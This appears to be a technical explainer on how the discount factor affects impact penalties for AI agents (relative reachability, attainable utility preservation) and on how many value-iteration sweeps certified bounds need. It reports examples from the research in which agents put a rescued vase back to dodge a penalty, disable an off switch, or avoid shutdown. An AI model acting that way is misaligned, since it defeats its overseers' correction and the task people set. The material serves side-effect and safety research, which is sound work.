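# Discount factors and the cost of certifying discounted reachability and auxiliary values

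## Discounted reachability, auxiliary values and what it means to certify them

An impact measure is a term in an AI agent's reward that penalises the agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The agent is a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can, and designers forget to include things in the reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to get from one point to another quickly, with a vase on the shortest path and nothing in the reward about vases. Listing everything the robot must spare works only in narrow settings. Banning all irreversible acts is too strict, because the robot could never break eggs to make an omelette. An impact measure penalises the agent for the options it destroys, but lets a large enough task reward outweigh the penalty.

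To do that, the designer needs a score for each option. The score can measure how soon the agent could reach a given state, or how well it could pursue some goal other than its task. Both kinds usually depend on a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for every step of delay. The discount factor affects how much distant options count and how hard it is to compute the scores with a guarantee.

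### A room with two vases

The setting is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), which has finite sets of states and actions and, for every state x and action a, a probability p(z | x, a) that the next state is z. A reward function r(x, a) assigns a number to each state-action pair.

Krakovna and colleagues work through a small example, a room with a left vase and a right vase. The room has four states: both intact, left broken, right broken, and both broken. The agent can do nothing, break the left vase or break the right one, and no action repairs anything. Every transition in this example is certain, though an MDP also allows chance, such as a blow that lands only half the time.

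A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a finite discounted MDP, the designer need only consider policies that pick one fixed action per state. The course notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* (2024) prove that no policy that uses memory or randomness does better.

With discount factor γ, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore has a total value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is also called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

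The Bellman operator B takes a guess v at the value of every state and returns a revised guess:

(Bv)(x) = max over a of [ r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · v(z) ]

For each state, B computes the best sum of immediate reward and discounted next value, using the old guess for the next value. The optimal values are the only ones that B leaves unchanged. Value iteration applies B to all states repeatedly, and it approaches the optimal values from any starting guess.

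Suppose the reward is 1 for every step that begins with the left vase intact, γ = 0.9, and the initial guess is 0 everywhere. In the state where both vases are intact, successive sweeps give 1, then 1.9, then 2.71. The true value is 10, which no finite number of sweeps reaches exactly.

### Two scores for an option

Discounted reachability treats a state as the option. Let N be the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, infinite if it never arrives. Then

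R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where E is the average over chance. Krakovna and colleagues give the recursive form:

R(y; y) = 1, and for x ≠ y, R(x; y) = γ · max over a of Σ_z p(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

This is the Bellman step again, with no rewards along the way and the target's value fixed at 1. The state "both broken" is two steps from "both intact", so its score from there is γ². The score of "both intact" from "both broken" is 0. If hitting the left vase broke it only half the time, the score of "left broken" from "both intact" would solve R = γ(½ + ½R), which gives about 0.82 at γ = 0.9. Every score lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, delay no longer lowers the score, and R is the largest probability of ever reaching the target.

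Researchers who verify hardware and software use the same quantity. In *Quantitative Verification and Control via the Mu-Calculus*, de Alfaro (2003) assigns the value α^k to a run that reaches its target after k steps, where α is the discount factor. He points out that without discounting, a system passes a reachability test even if it reaches the target long after its reasonable life expectancy.

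An auxiliary value treats a goal as the option. For a reward function r other than the agent's task,

V_r(x) = max over policies of E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(x_t, a_t) ]

and Q_r(x, a) is the same quantity when the first action has to be a. For rewards between 0 and 1 these values run from 0 up to 1/(1−γ). The ceiling is within easy reach, as the left-vase reward showed.

### Three penalties and their baselines

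Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced, is the average loss of reachability over all states. For a current state s and a baseline state s′ with which to compare it,

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states. The agent receives its task reward minus β times d, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the agent has broken the left vase and the baseline is "both intact". The reachability of "both intact" has dropped from 1 to 0 and that of "right broken" from γ to 0. The remaining two states have come closer, and the truncation at zero ignores gains. The penalty is (1 + γ)/4, or 0.475 at γ = 0.9.

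Attainable utility preservation (AUP) works with auxiliary values. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, take a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i with values Q_i and compare each action with doing nothing:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing) |

SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, nothing)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take two auxiliary rewards in the room, one for each intact vase, with γ = 0.9. Doing nothing has value 10 under each reward. Breaking the left vase has value 1 under the left vase's reward, from the step already under way, and 10 under the right vase's. PENALTY is therefore 9, SCALE is 20, and the deduction is 0.45λ. Dividing by SCALE matters because auxiliary rewards come in arbitrary units, but SCALE must be positive, and here it would be zero if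 both vases were already broken. Turner and colleagues therefore ask for strictly positive rewards when SCALE takes this form, and they also allow dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead.

AUP penalizes increases in auxiliary values as well as decreases. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps options it would otherwise have lost, so penalizing only decreases would let it avoid shutdown without penalty.

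The third design is a bonus for options kept. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine that after the current task the agent will get another one, drawn at random, which consists in reaching some goal state. In its full form the future-task reward is

r_aux(s, s′) = β · D(s) · Σ_i F(i) · E[ γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′)) ]

F(i) is the probability of task i, N_i is the number of steps to its goal, and D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1−γ before that. The maximum is there because a reference agent starts at the baseline state s′ and heads for the same goal, and whichever agent arrives first waits for the other. In a deterministic world, this expectation is the smaller of the two reachabilities, and the incentives are the same as under relative reachability. For example, in the room with all four goals equally likely, leaving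 the vases alone earns (1 + 2γ + γ²)/4 before the factors β and D, and breaking the left one earns (γ + γ²)/4, so the gap is again (1 + γ)/4.

All of these designs depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, for instance by taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive, but an agent that has earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removes the incentive to undo the rescue, but on its own it misses harm that happens later.

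### Discounting as a chance of ending

Another way to read γ is to suppose that the process ends with probability 1−γ before each step. It then survives N steps with probability γ^N. Averaging over N gives E[γ^N] as the probability of reaching the target before the process ends, so discounted reachability is ordinary reachability in a process that may end before any step.

The discounted recursion for the room is, term by term, the undiscounted recursion for an enlarged room. The enlarged room has one extra state, called "over", from which nothing is reachable. Every original transition probability is multiplied by γ, and the remaining 1−γ goes to "over". Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, derive the equivalence with an independent random stopping time that equals n with probability (1−γ)γ^n. They also warn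 that a small discount factor, which makes early stopping likely, can be counterproductive if the target is hard to reach that early.

Auxiliary values can be interpreted in the same way. V_r is the expected total undiscounted reward before the process ends, and the average number of rewarded steps is 1/(1−γ). The course notes give the example of a machine that earns a dollar a day and breaks down each night with probability p, so the discount factor is 1−p.

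How to score an episode that ends early is also a modelling choice. For reachability, ending early counts as failure. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also treats γ as the probability that an episode continues, but its problem is to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard, and it scores a stopped episode by the state it stopped in.

A designer who picks γ = 0.99 scores options as if the world had a one per cent chance of ending at each step. The designer doesn't have to believe that the room will vanish, and can ask whether this is a sensible way to score options.

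### More than one discount factor

A design can contain up to three discount factors, and papers do not always distinguish them. One applies to the agent's task and another to the reachabilities or auxiliary values. Some designs also use one for rollouts of inaction, which simulate what happens if the agent now does nothing for a while.

Rollouts are used to account for delayed effects. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. The auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on, which makes disabling the switch at once worth 1/(1−γ). If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so by their count the one-step comparison yields a penalty of only 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would yield 1/(1−γ). Simulating further inaction includes the shutdown in the comparison. Krakovna and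 colleagues' 2018 version replaces each option score V with a weighted average over the simulated steps, (1−γ) Σ_k γ^k V(s_k), where s_k is the state after k further steps of inaction.

That version uses one discount factor for reachability, which may equal 1, and another for both the task and the rollouts. Turner and colleagues use a single γ, 0.996 by default, for the task and the auxiliary values, and their planning agents simulate inaction up to a fixed time step with no extra discounting. The future-task design also uses a single γ. Raising γ makes the agent more patient about its task, gives distant goals more weight, and shrinks the factor 1−γ in front of the bonus.

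The survival reading does not extend to sums of differently discounted terms, so it is safer to apply it to one score at a time. Shwartz (2001), in *Death and Discounting*, shows that a weighted sum of several discounted costs, each with its own factor, describes a process with partial information and not, in general, one with several time scales. From here on, γ without qualification means the factor inside the reachabilities or auxiliary values.

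### What a certificate proves

Certifying a score means proving a lower and an upper bound on it. The two bounds form a certified interval, which contains the true score.

For the left-vase reward at γ = 0.9, such a proof needs only one application of the Bellman operator per bound. Suppose someone proposes upper bounds of 12 for the states where the left vase is intact and 0 for the others. Applying the operator changes 12 to 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8 and leaves 0 unchanged, so no entry increases. Because the operator preserves order, further applications can't increase any entry either, and because they converge to the true value, that value is at most 12 where the vase is intact. A proposal of 9 for the same states becomes 9.1, so the entries never decrease and 9 is a lower bound. The certified interval for these states is [9, 12], regardless of who proposed the numbers or how they found them.

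Certificates are useful because of this independence from the solver. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list bugs, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, floating-point rounding and faults in third-party libraries as sources of error in programs that analyse MDPs. They have the program output a certificate with its answer, and a small, formally verified checker tests the certificate. Their bounds apply to undiscounted reachability and expected rewards in any finite MDP. They also cover discounted reachability, because it is an undiscounted probability in the room with the extra state.

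A certificate applies only to the given model. If the real left vase is glued to its shelf, or the room holds a third vase that nobody modelled, the interval is still correct for the MDP but may be useless for the room. Discounting gives some protection against slight modelling errors, since *Discounting the future in systems theory* shows that small perturbations of a system cause only small changes in its discounted properties. Relying on this protection still requires establishing that the error is small.

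A certified interval bounds the auxiliary value that goes into the penalty, and it helps only if it is narrow enough to tell a broken vase from an intact one. It should not be confused with a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) builds on the AUP penalty and gives a guarantee about outcomes. The limits it names in AUP include the need for optimal auxiliary Q-values and the lack of a formal guarantee on how often the agent does harm. Its method accepts arbitrary scoring functions in place of Q-values and adjusts the strength of the penalty during use, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays below a chosen target.

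At γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the left-vase value is 100 instead of 10, and the imagined process lasts ten times as long on average. What does the designer gain from a γ nearer to one, and how much work does it take to certify the result?

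## How the discount factor weighs distant and delayed losses

Raising γ gives distant options more weight in an impact penalty. If the agent destroys an option it could certainly have reached in d steps, the option's reachability falls from γ^d to 0, which adds γ^d to the sum inside relative reachability. This weight halves with every additional ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps of distance. For γ close to one, this half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

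| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of an option 50 steps away | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.005 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.08 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.61 | 69 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 0.82 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 0.95 | 693 |

At γ = 0.9, a robot incurs almost no penalty for wrecking a storeroom 50 steps away. It would have to wreck about 190 such storerooms to match the penalty for losing a single option at distance zero. At γ = 0.99, two would be enough.

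When the number of steps N is random, a fixed policy's score is E[γ^N], which is the probability of reaching the target multiplied by the average of γ^N over the runs that reach it. At γ = 0.9, a score of 0.005 can therefore mean that the agent is certain to arrive in 50 steps or that it will almost certainly never arrive. The score is also higher when arrival times vary than when they are fixed at the same mean. At the same γ, an option equally likely to be 10 or 90 steps away scores 0.17, more than thirty times the score of an option that is always 50 steps away.

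Heavy discounting can hide real damage. Suppose there are two ways into the storeroom. The corridor takes 50 steps and always works. The robot can also try to jump a gap in one step, which works one time in a hundred and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. At γ = 0.9 the corridor has a discounted value of 0.005 and the jump 0.009. Reachability is measured under the best policy, so the storeroom scores 0.009. If the agent bricks up the corridor, the score stays at 0.009 and the storeroom adds nothing to the penalty, even though the chance of ever getting in drops from 1 to 0.01. At γ = 0.99 the same act lowers the score from 0.61 to 0.01.

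*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on reaching a goal at minimum cost while avoiding hazards, calls this shrinkage "discount-induced attenuation". Its discounted value function gives a certified lower bound on the probability of success, but on long tasks the bound can be far below the true probability. The paper proposes dividing the discounted value by a factor computed over successful runs only. This corrects for the shrinkage, but the result is an estimate rather than a certified bound.

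Another option is to remove the discount. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent with one value function for its reward and another for its violations of norms. It recommends γ = 1 for the violations whenever episodes are sure to end, so that a distant but inevitable violation keeps its full weight. An impact penalty could also use γ = 1 in such episodes, but this would involve a trade-off.

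### Trading one loss against many delays

An agent can also make an option slower to reach without destroying it. One extra step lowers the score from γ^d to γ^(d+1), which is a drop of γ^d(1−γ). Losing the option altogether costs γ^d. The ratio of the two costs is

γ^d / [γ^d(1−γ)] = 1/(1−γ)

which is the effective horizon, whatever the distance d. At γ = 0.9, losing one option costs as much as delaying ten equally distant options by one step each. At 0.99 it costs as much as a hundred such delays, at 0.996 as much as 250, and at 0.999 as much as a thousand.

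Suppose a robot must either ruin one option permanently or leave a trolley where it adds one step to reaching each of eleven others at the same distance. At γ = 0.9, ruining the option carries the smaller penalty, though most designers would prefer that the robot leave the trolley.

The exchange rate applies to delays spread over different options. Delaying a single option by n steps lowers the discounted value by γ^d(1−γ^n), which is always less than the reduction from losing the option. If the delay is as long as the effective horizon, the reduction is about 63 per cent of that from a loss.

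Ordinary movement causes a lot of small delays. Take a corridor in which the designer scores the reachability of places, regardless of what else has changed. There are 50 squares behind the robot, counting the one it stands on, and a storeroom 50 steps ahead. Compared with standing still, a step forward puts every square behind the robot one step further away. The total cost, before division by the number of places, is

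(1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γ^49) = 1 − γ^50

The places ahead have come closer, but relative reachability ignores gains. If the robot instead pressed a button that sealed the storeroom forever, the penalty would be γ^50. At γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.995 for the harmless step and 0.005 for sealing the storeroom. At γ = 0.99, it is 0.39 for the step and 0.61 for the sealing, and at γ = 0.999 the penalty for the sealing is almost twenty times that for the step. The two penalties are equal when γ^50 = ½, at γ ≈ 0.986, where the discount's half-life equals the distance to the storeroom.

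Changing β cannot correct the ordering at γ = 0.9, because β multiplies both losses. A β large enough to protect the storeroom would keep the robot from moving at all.

But a very high γ penalises delays too little. If a fire exit is blocked so that it takes another hundred steps to reach, the penalty at γ = 0.99 is 63 per cent of the penalty for losing the exit entirely. At γ = 0.999 it is less than 10 per cent, and at γ = 1 it is zero. Krakovna and colleagues point out that undiscounted reachability penalises only irreversible transitions, while discounted reachability also penalises reversible ones. A designer who cares about the fire exit therefore has a reason to keep γ below 1 even if computation is not a concern.

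### Distant options and later losses

So far, the agent has immediately damaged a distant option. Damage can also come later. If the agent puts a vase on a long conveyor belt, the vase is intact and close by, but it will break in 50 steps unless someone takes it off.

Under the stepwise baseline, raising γ, even to 1, does not make the penalty capture this loss. Right after the agent puts the vase on the belt, it can still take the vase off, so the states with an intact vase remain reachable and the penalty is small. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing would also have led to a broken vase, so the comparison shows no difference.

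Inaction rollouts catch it, because they compare what happens if the agent does nothing from now on with what would have happened if it had done nothing a step earlier. In the stepwise design of Krakovna and colleagues, the rollouts use the task's discount factor and not γ. Call it γ_roll, so that the score k steps into a rollout has weight (1−γ_roll)·γ_roll^k. If the two rollouts agree until step m, and from then on the option is worth γ^d in one of them and 0 in the other, the difference between the averages is

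(1−γ_roll) · Σ_{k≥m} γ_roll^k · γ^d = γ_roll^m · γ^d

The penalty therefore discounts distance and delay separately. Setting the reachability discount γ to 1 removes only the discount for distance. With γ_roll = 0.99, a vase that breaks after 50 steps still counts for only 0.61 as much as a vase broken now.

Turner and colleagues' planning agents avoid this extra discount by comparing the rollouts only at the ninth time step. But, as Krakovna and colleagues object, a comparison at a single moment leaves out whatever happens later. In Turner and colleagues' small worlds, the length of the rollout didn't affect the results as long as it covered the relevant events, but the length would matter on a 50-step conveyor belt.

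Rollouts also fail to prevent some delayed losses. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent is penalized. It can't avoid this penalty, because it has to open the door to get out. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no incentive to close it.

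No value of γ or γ_roll changes this, because the baseline causes the problem. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, where the vase is still standing. That comparison gives the agent a reason to undo its own damage by closing the door. But depending on γ, it can also lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### Attainable utility when γ is close to one

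Both parts of the AUP ratio, PENALTY and SCALE, change with γ. PENALTY behaves very differently for reversible and for lasting changes.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a bound for the reversible ones. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′ with certainty in k₁ steps, and back again in k₂ steps. Then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

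| V(s) − V(s′) | ≤ (1−γ^k)/(1−γ), where k is the larger of k₁ and k₂

From s, the agent can walk to s′ in k₁ steps, collecting no negative reward on the way, and then do as well as if it had started there. So V(s) is at least γ^k₁ · V(s′), and V(s′) exceeds V(s) by at most (1−γ^k₁) · V(s′). Since no value exceeds 1/(1−γ), the bound for this direction follows. The other direction works the same way.

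As γ approaches one, the bound approaches k. A change that takes k steps to undo reduces the total reward by at most k steps' worth, however close γ is to one. The auxiliary values usually grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ), and so does SCALE, the denominator. The ratio for a reversible change then goes to zero.

In the room with two vases, suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that begins with the left vase intact and in view, and the other does the same for the right vase. The agent can throw a cloth over the left vase and take it off again in one step. Covering the vase loses one step of reward, with discounted value γ, while breaking it loses γ/(1−γ). Dividing each loss by SCALE, which is 2/(1−γ) in both cases, gives γ(1−γ)/2 for covering the vase and γ/2 for breaking it.

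| γ | Ratio for covering the vase | Ratio for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.450 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.498 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 0.4995 |

The loss from breaking the vase is 1/(1−γ) times the loss from covering it, the same ratio as for reachability. The limit of ½ means that breaking the left vase removes half of the long-run reward available across the two auxiliary goals.

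As γ approaches 1, the ratio of the loss to the auxiliary value reflects only the change in long-run reward per step, so it leaves out some irreversible losses. For example, an auxiliary reward might pay 0.1 at every step, plus 0.9 for each step on which a certain candle burns. If the candle can burn for ten steps, destroying it unlit is irreversible but loses at most nine units of reward. The auxiliary value is at least 0.1/(1−γ), so the ratio is at most 90(1−γ), which is 0.09 at γ = 0.999 and zero in the limit. Relative reachability counts this loss in full at γ = 1, because the state with a burning candle can never be reached again.

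In a larger environment, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a version of AUP without SCALE, whose penalty is λ times the average absolute change in auxiliary value. As γ rises, this penalty stays roughly the same for a reversible change but grows for a lasting one. With the left-vase reward alone, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the penalty for the cloth from 0.9λ to 0.99λ, and the penalty for the breakage from 9λ to 99λ. A designer who changes γ in this version therefore has to choose λ again.

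### A comparison of 0.99 with 1

Krakovna and colleagues tested reachability with γ = 0.99 and with γ = 1 in gridworlds, small grids where the agent moves one square at a time. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values and updates it after each step. The agents gradually stopped exploring over 9,000 episodes, then ran for another 1,000 without exploring. For each penalty and gridworld, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average performance over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and rescaled them so that 1 represents the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired behaviour.

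In the vase world, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The inaction baseline compares the current state with one where the agent never acted. With this baseline and relative reachability at γ = 0.99, the agent scored 0. It took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back. At γ = 1, with the standard version of relative reachability, which counts only decreases in reachability, the agent left the vase off the belt.

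In the comparison world the vase has broken, so states with a broken vase are immediately reachable. After the agent rescues the vase, those states are a few steps away, because the agent would first have to put the vase back on the belt and wait. At γ = 0.99 this delay counts as a loss of reachability, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the vase is broken. At γ = 1 the delay doesn't reduce reachability, so the rescue carries no penalty and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. A version that penalised increases in reachability as well as decreases failed even at γ = 1, because states with an intact vase are reachable after the rescue but not in the comparison world.

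Raising γ slightly closer to one does not stop the agent from putting the vase back, even though discounted reachability converges to undiscounted reachability. The penalty shrinks smoothly as γ approaches one, but the behaviour changes only at γ = 1. The agent has already collected its reward, and moving doesn't reduce that reward in this world, so even a tiny penalty makes putting the vase back the better choice for an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues observed the same behaviour in an agent that used relative reachability with γ = 0.996 and the same kind of baseline, and that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

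The stepwise baseline removed the problem at both discounts. In the other environments, γ hardly mattered. In the sushi example, the outcome depended on the baseline. In a world with a box that the agent could push into a corner, relative reachability did nearly as well as possible at 0.99 and at 1. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability led the agent to disable its off switch at both discounts if it penalised only decreases in reachability, and at neither if it penalised all changes. The vase result is a good reason to choose γ and the baseline together, but not a general argument for γ = 1.

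Krakovna and colleagues left out undiscounted auxiliary values because of convergence problems. Such problems are expected under their definition, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity without discounting. Reachability never exceeds 1, so it doesn't have this problem.

### A sweep over γ

Turner and colleagues varied γ more finely, for an AUP agent that learned everything from experience. Their Options world contains a crate, which the agent can irreversibly push into a corner on its way to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 1, and cornering the crate incurs a penalty of 2 that the agent never observes. Episodes last at most 20 steps. By default, the agent has 30 auxiliary rewards, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state, and λ is 0.67. The agent explores at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly follows its current policy for 2,000 more.

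Low γ increased the penalty for movement, because the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings. Performance in Options was best at about γ = 0.996 and fell as γ approached one. Turner and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger number of samples needed to learn the auxiliary values.

If the agent can undo a move in one step, the argument behind the bound on reversible changes limits the ratio of PENALTY to SCALE to (1−γ)/γ. At λ = 0.67, the movement penalty then lowers the reward for such a move by at most 0.67 when γ is 0.5, at most 0.07 when γ is 0.9, and less than 0.003 when γ is 0.996. The typical reduction is smaller, but at γ = 0.5 the penalties for a few steps could still cancel the whole reward for reaching the goal.

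Turner and colleagues use the same γ for the task and the auxiliary values, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of discounting the auxiliary values. Lowering γ also makes the goal less attractive. At γ = 0.5, a goal six steps away is worth about 0.016. The agent may perform poorly at low γ partly because the goal is worth too little to pursue. Holding the task's discount fixed while varying the auxiliary discount would separate the two effects.

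The fall at the upper end reflects the difficulty of learning in gridworlds, not of certification. The agent had to estimate 30 sets of auxiliary values from at most 120,000 observed steps, many of them repeats. A designer with a known model already has every transition probability, so certification requires no samples, only the arithmetic needed to prove an upper and a lower bound. Both tasks get harder as γ approaches one, because information about rewards has to travel back over a longer horizon, but their difficulty need not grow at the same rate. The optimum of 0.996 depends on the training budget and might well have been higher with more episodes. It doesn't indicate which γ a solver with a known model can handle.

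These experiments also don't test distances like the 50 steps in the table above. Over 20 steps, the weight of an option is 0.82 at γ = 0.99, 0.92 at 0.996 and 1 without discounting. The case for a high γ in larger worlds rests on the arithmetic of γ^d, not on gridworld results.

### Discount settings in later work

In their future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for agents that computed the bonus exactly and γ = 0.95 for agents that estimated it with a small neural network. They averaged results over 10 seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the neural ones. With a do-nothing baseline, the exact agents caused no side effects in any of the worlds where they could run. The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

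The neural agents averaged 0.12 side effects per episode in the vase world, 0.22 in the box world, 0.53 in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle. Agents without the bonus caused 1, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The lower discount may explain the remaining side effects, since 0.95 has a half-life of only 14 steps. But the two kinds of agent also differ in how they compute the bonus, and the comparison can't separate these possible causes.

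Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli also tested AUP in a larger environment, SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life with billions of states and many fragile patterns that the agent can destroy. The discount factor there appears to have been 0.97, which gives an option 50 steps away a weight of 0.22. AUP still worked well in a task with randomly spawning cells, where Turner reports that it caused 39 per cent of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty and earned 111 per cent of the reward. In another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects. The researchers varied λ, the number of training environments, and the number and complexity of the auxiliary rewards, but not γ. It is therefore unclear whether a higher discount factor would have prevented more side effects or made the values too hard for the neural network to learn.

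Turner's dissertation also contains a theoretical reason for keeping the discount factors apart. In his model, the agent doesn't know the true reward function at first, and at every step there is a probability p that the designer reveals it. Until then, the best policy maximises

(1−p) · (average reward) + p · (average optimal value at discount γ)

where both averages run over the reward functions that might turn out to be the true one. It discounts this sum over time by (1−p)γ, and not by γ. With γ = 0.996 and p = 0.1, the agent should value the options it keeps at 0.996 but add up its rewards before the correction at about 0.90. Under these assumptions the options deserve a longer horizon than the interim task. The accompanying experiments kept γ at 0.996 and checked how well AUP agents did when the designer changed their goal at step 10. Out of 1,000 random goals, the AUP agent beat an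 agent without a penalty on 780 in the Options world, and on 493 in a world where it could bump into a person.

There appears to be no later sweep of γ for an impact measure through 2026, but recent work on reachability for control offers a reason to discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) presents a method for training neural networks to compute which states allow a controller to stay safe or reach a goal. The method works over a fixed number of steps, so it converges without a discount. The paper's reason for using its optional discount is that it can make learning easier by giving the agent a denser signal and an incentive to reach the goal early. A γ below one can therefore be convenient for a designer who learns the scores, even where convergence doesn't require it.

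## How many iterations a guaranteed bound needs

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the weight of an option 50 steps away, from 0.005 to 0.61. It also increases the number of sweeps that value iteration needs for a certified interval of width 0.01, from 44 to 459. The designer can calculate these counts before running anything, because they depend only on γ, the desired width and the range in which the scores must lie.

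### Why every sweep shrinks the error

Take two value vectors u and v, and measure the distance between them by their largest disagreement at any state:

‖u − v‖ = max over x of | u(x) − v(x) |

In this largest-error norm the Bellman operator B is a contraction with factor γ, which means that for any u and v

‖Bu − Bv‖ ≤ γ · ‖u − v‖

The proof in Rawat (2026), *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, rests on reusing an action. Pick a state x and let a be the best action there when u supplies the next values. The same action is available when v supplies them, though it may no longer be the best one. So

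(Bu)(x) = r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · u(z)

(Bv)(x) ≥ r(x, a) + γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · v(z)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the reward and leaves

(Bu)(x) − (Bv)(x) ≤ γ · Σ_z p(z | x, a) · [ u(z) − v(z) ] ≤ γ · ‖u − v‖

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Swapping u and v gives the same bound in the other direction. Since x could be any state, the inequality holds for every state.

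The optimal value vector V satisfies BV = V, so each sweep brings any guess closer to V by at least the factor γ. After n sweeps from a starting guess v,

‖Bⁿv − V‖ ≤ γⁿ · ‖v − V‖

The inequality also shows that B leaves only one vector unchanged. If there were two, the distance D between them would be at most γD, which is possible only if D = 0.

The argument applies to reachability with almost no change. The update returns 1 at the target for any guess, so there is no disagreement there. At every other state, the same proof holds with the reward set to zero.

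### Counting sweeps for reachability

Reachability scores lie between 0 and 1, which gives the designer two safe starting guesses. One run starts at 0 everywhere except the target, and the other starts at 1 everywhere. Because the update preserves order, the low run never rises above the true scores and the high run never falls below them. The two runs start at most 1 apart, so after n sweeps the interval between them is at most γⁿ wide. A width of ε or less is certain once

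n ≥ ln(1/ε) / ln(1/γ)

For γ close to one, ln(1/γ) is close to 1−γ, so the count is roughly ln(1/ε) effective horizons. This is 4.6 for ε = 0.01, and each further decimal digit adds another 2.3. Lengthening the horizon can therefore add many more sweeps than improving the accuracy. Starting from γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, making the interval ten times narrower adds about 230 sweeps, while raising γ to 0.999 at the original width adds more than 4,000.

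In the room with two vases, some of these intervals close much sooner. For the score of reaching "both broken" from "both intact", the high run gives 1, γ, γ² and the low run gives 0, 0, γ², so they meet after two sweeps. The formula is exact in the other direction, because the low run starts at the true score of 0 while the high run gives γⁿ after n sweeps. At γ = 0.999, certifying to within 0.01 that the option is gone takes 4,603 sweeps, even though the room has only four states. This is awkward for an impact measure, which is meant to detect lost options.

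A search of the transition graph would immediately find that "both intact" is unreachable, but it would not help if a repair were merely very unlikely. If an attempt to mend both vases works one time in a million and otherwise changes nothing, each sweep multiplies the interval's width by 0.999999γ, and the number of sweeps needed at γ = 0.999 drops only to 4,599.

A fixed width of 0.01 also flatters a low discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the storeroom 50 steps away scores 0.005, so an interval of width 0.01 can't tell it from a storeroom that is sealed. A fairer target is a width of 1 per cent of the storeroom's own score, or 0.01 · γ^50. Putting this into the formula gives

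n ≥ 50 + ln(100) / ln(1/γ)

which is 94 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 509 at γ = 0.99. The 50 is there because each sweep carries information back by one step. By this standard the higher discount costs about five times as much, not ten.

### Auxiliary values and the effect of scale

With rewards between 0 and 1, auxiliary values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Runs from these two extremes start 1/(1−γ) apart, so the interval after n sweeps is at most γⁿ/(1−γ) wide. The condition for a width of ε becomes

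n ≥ [ ln(1/ε) + ln(1/(1−γ)) ] / ln(1/γ)

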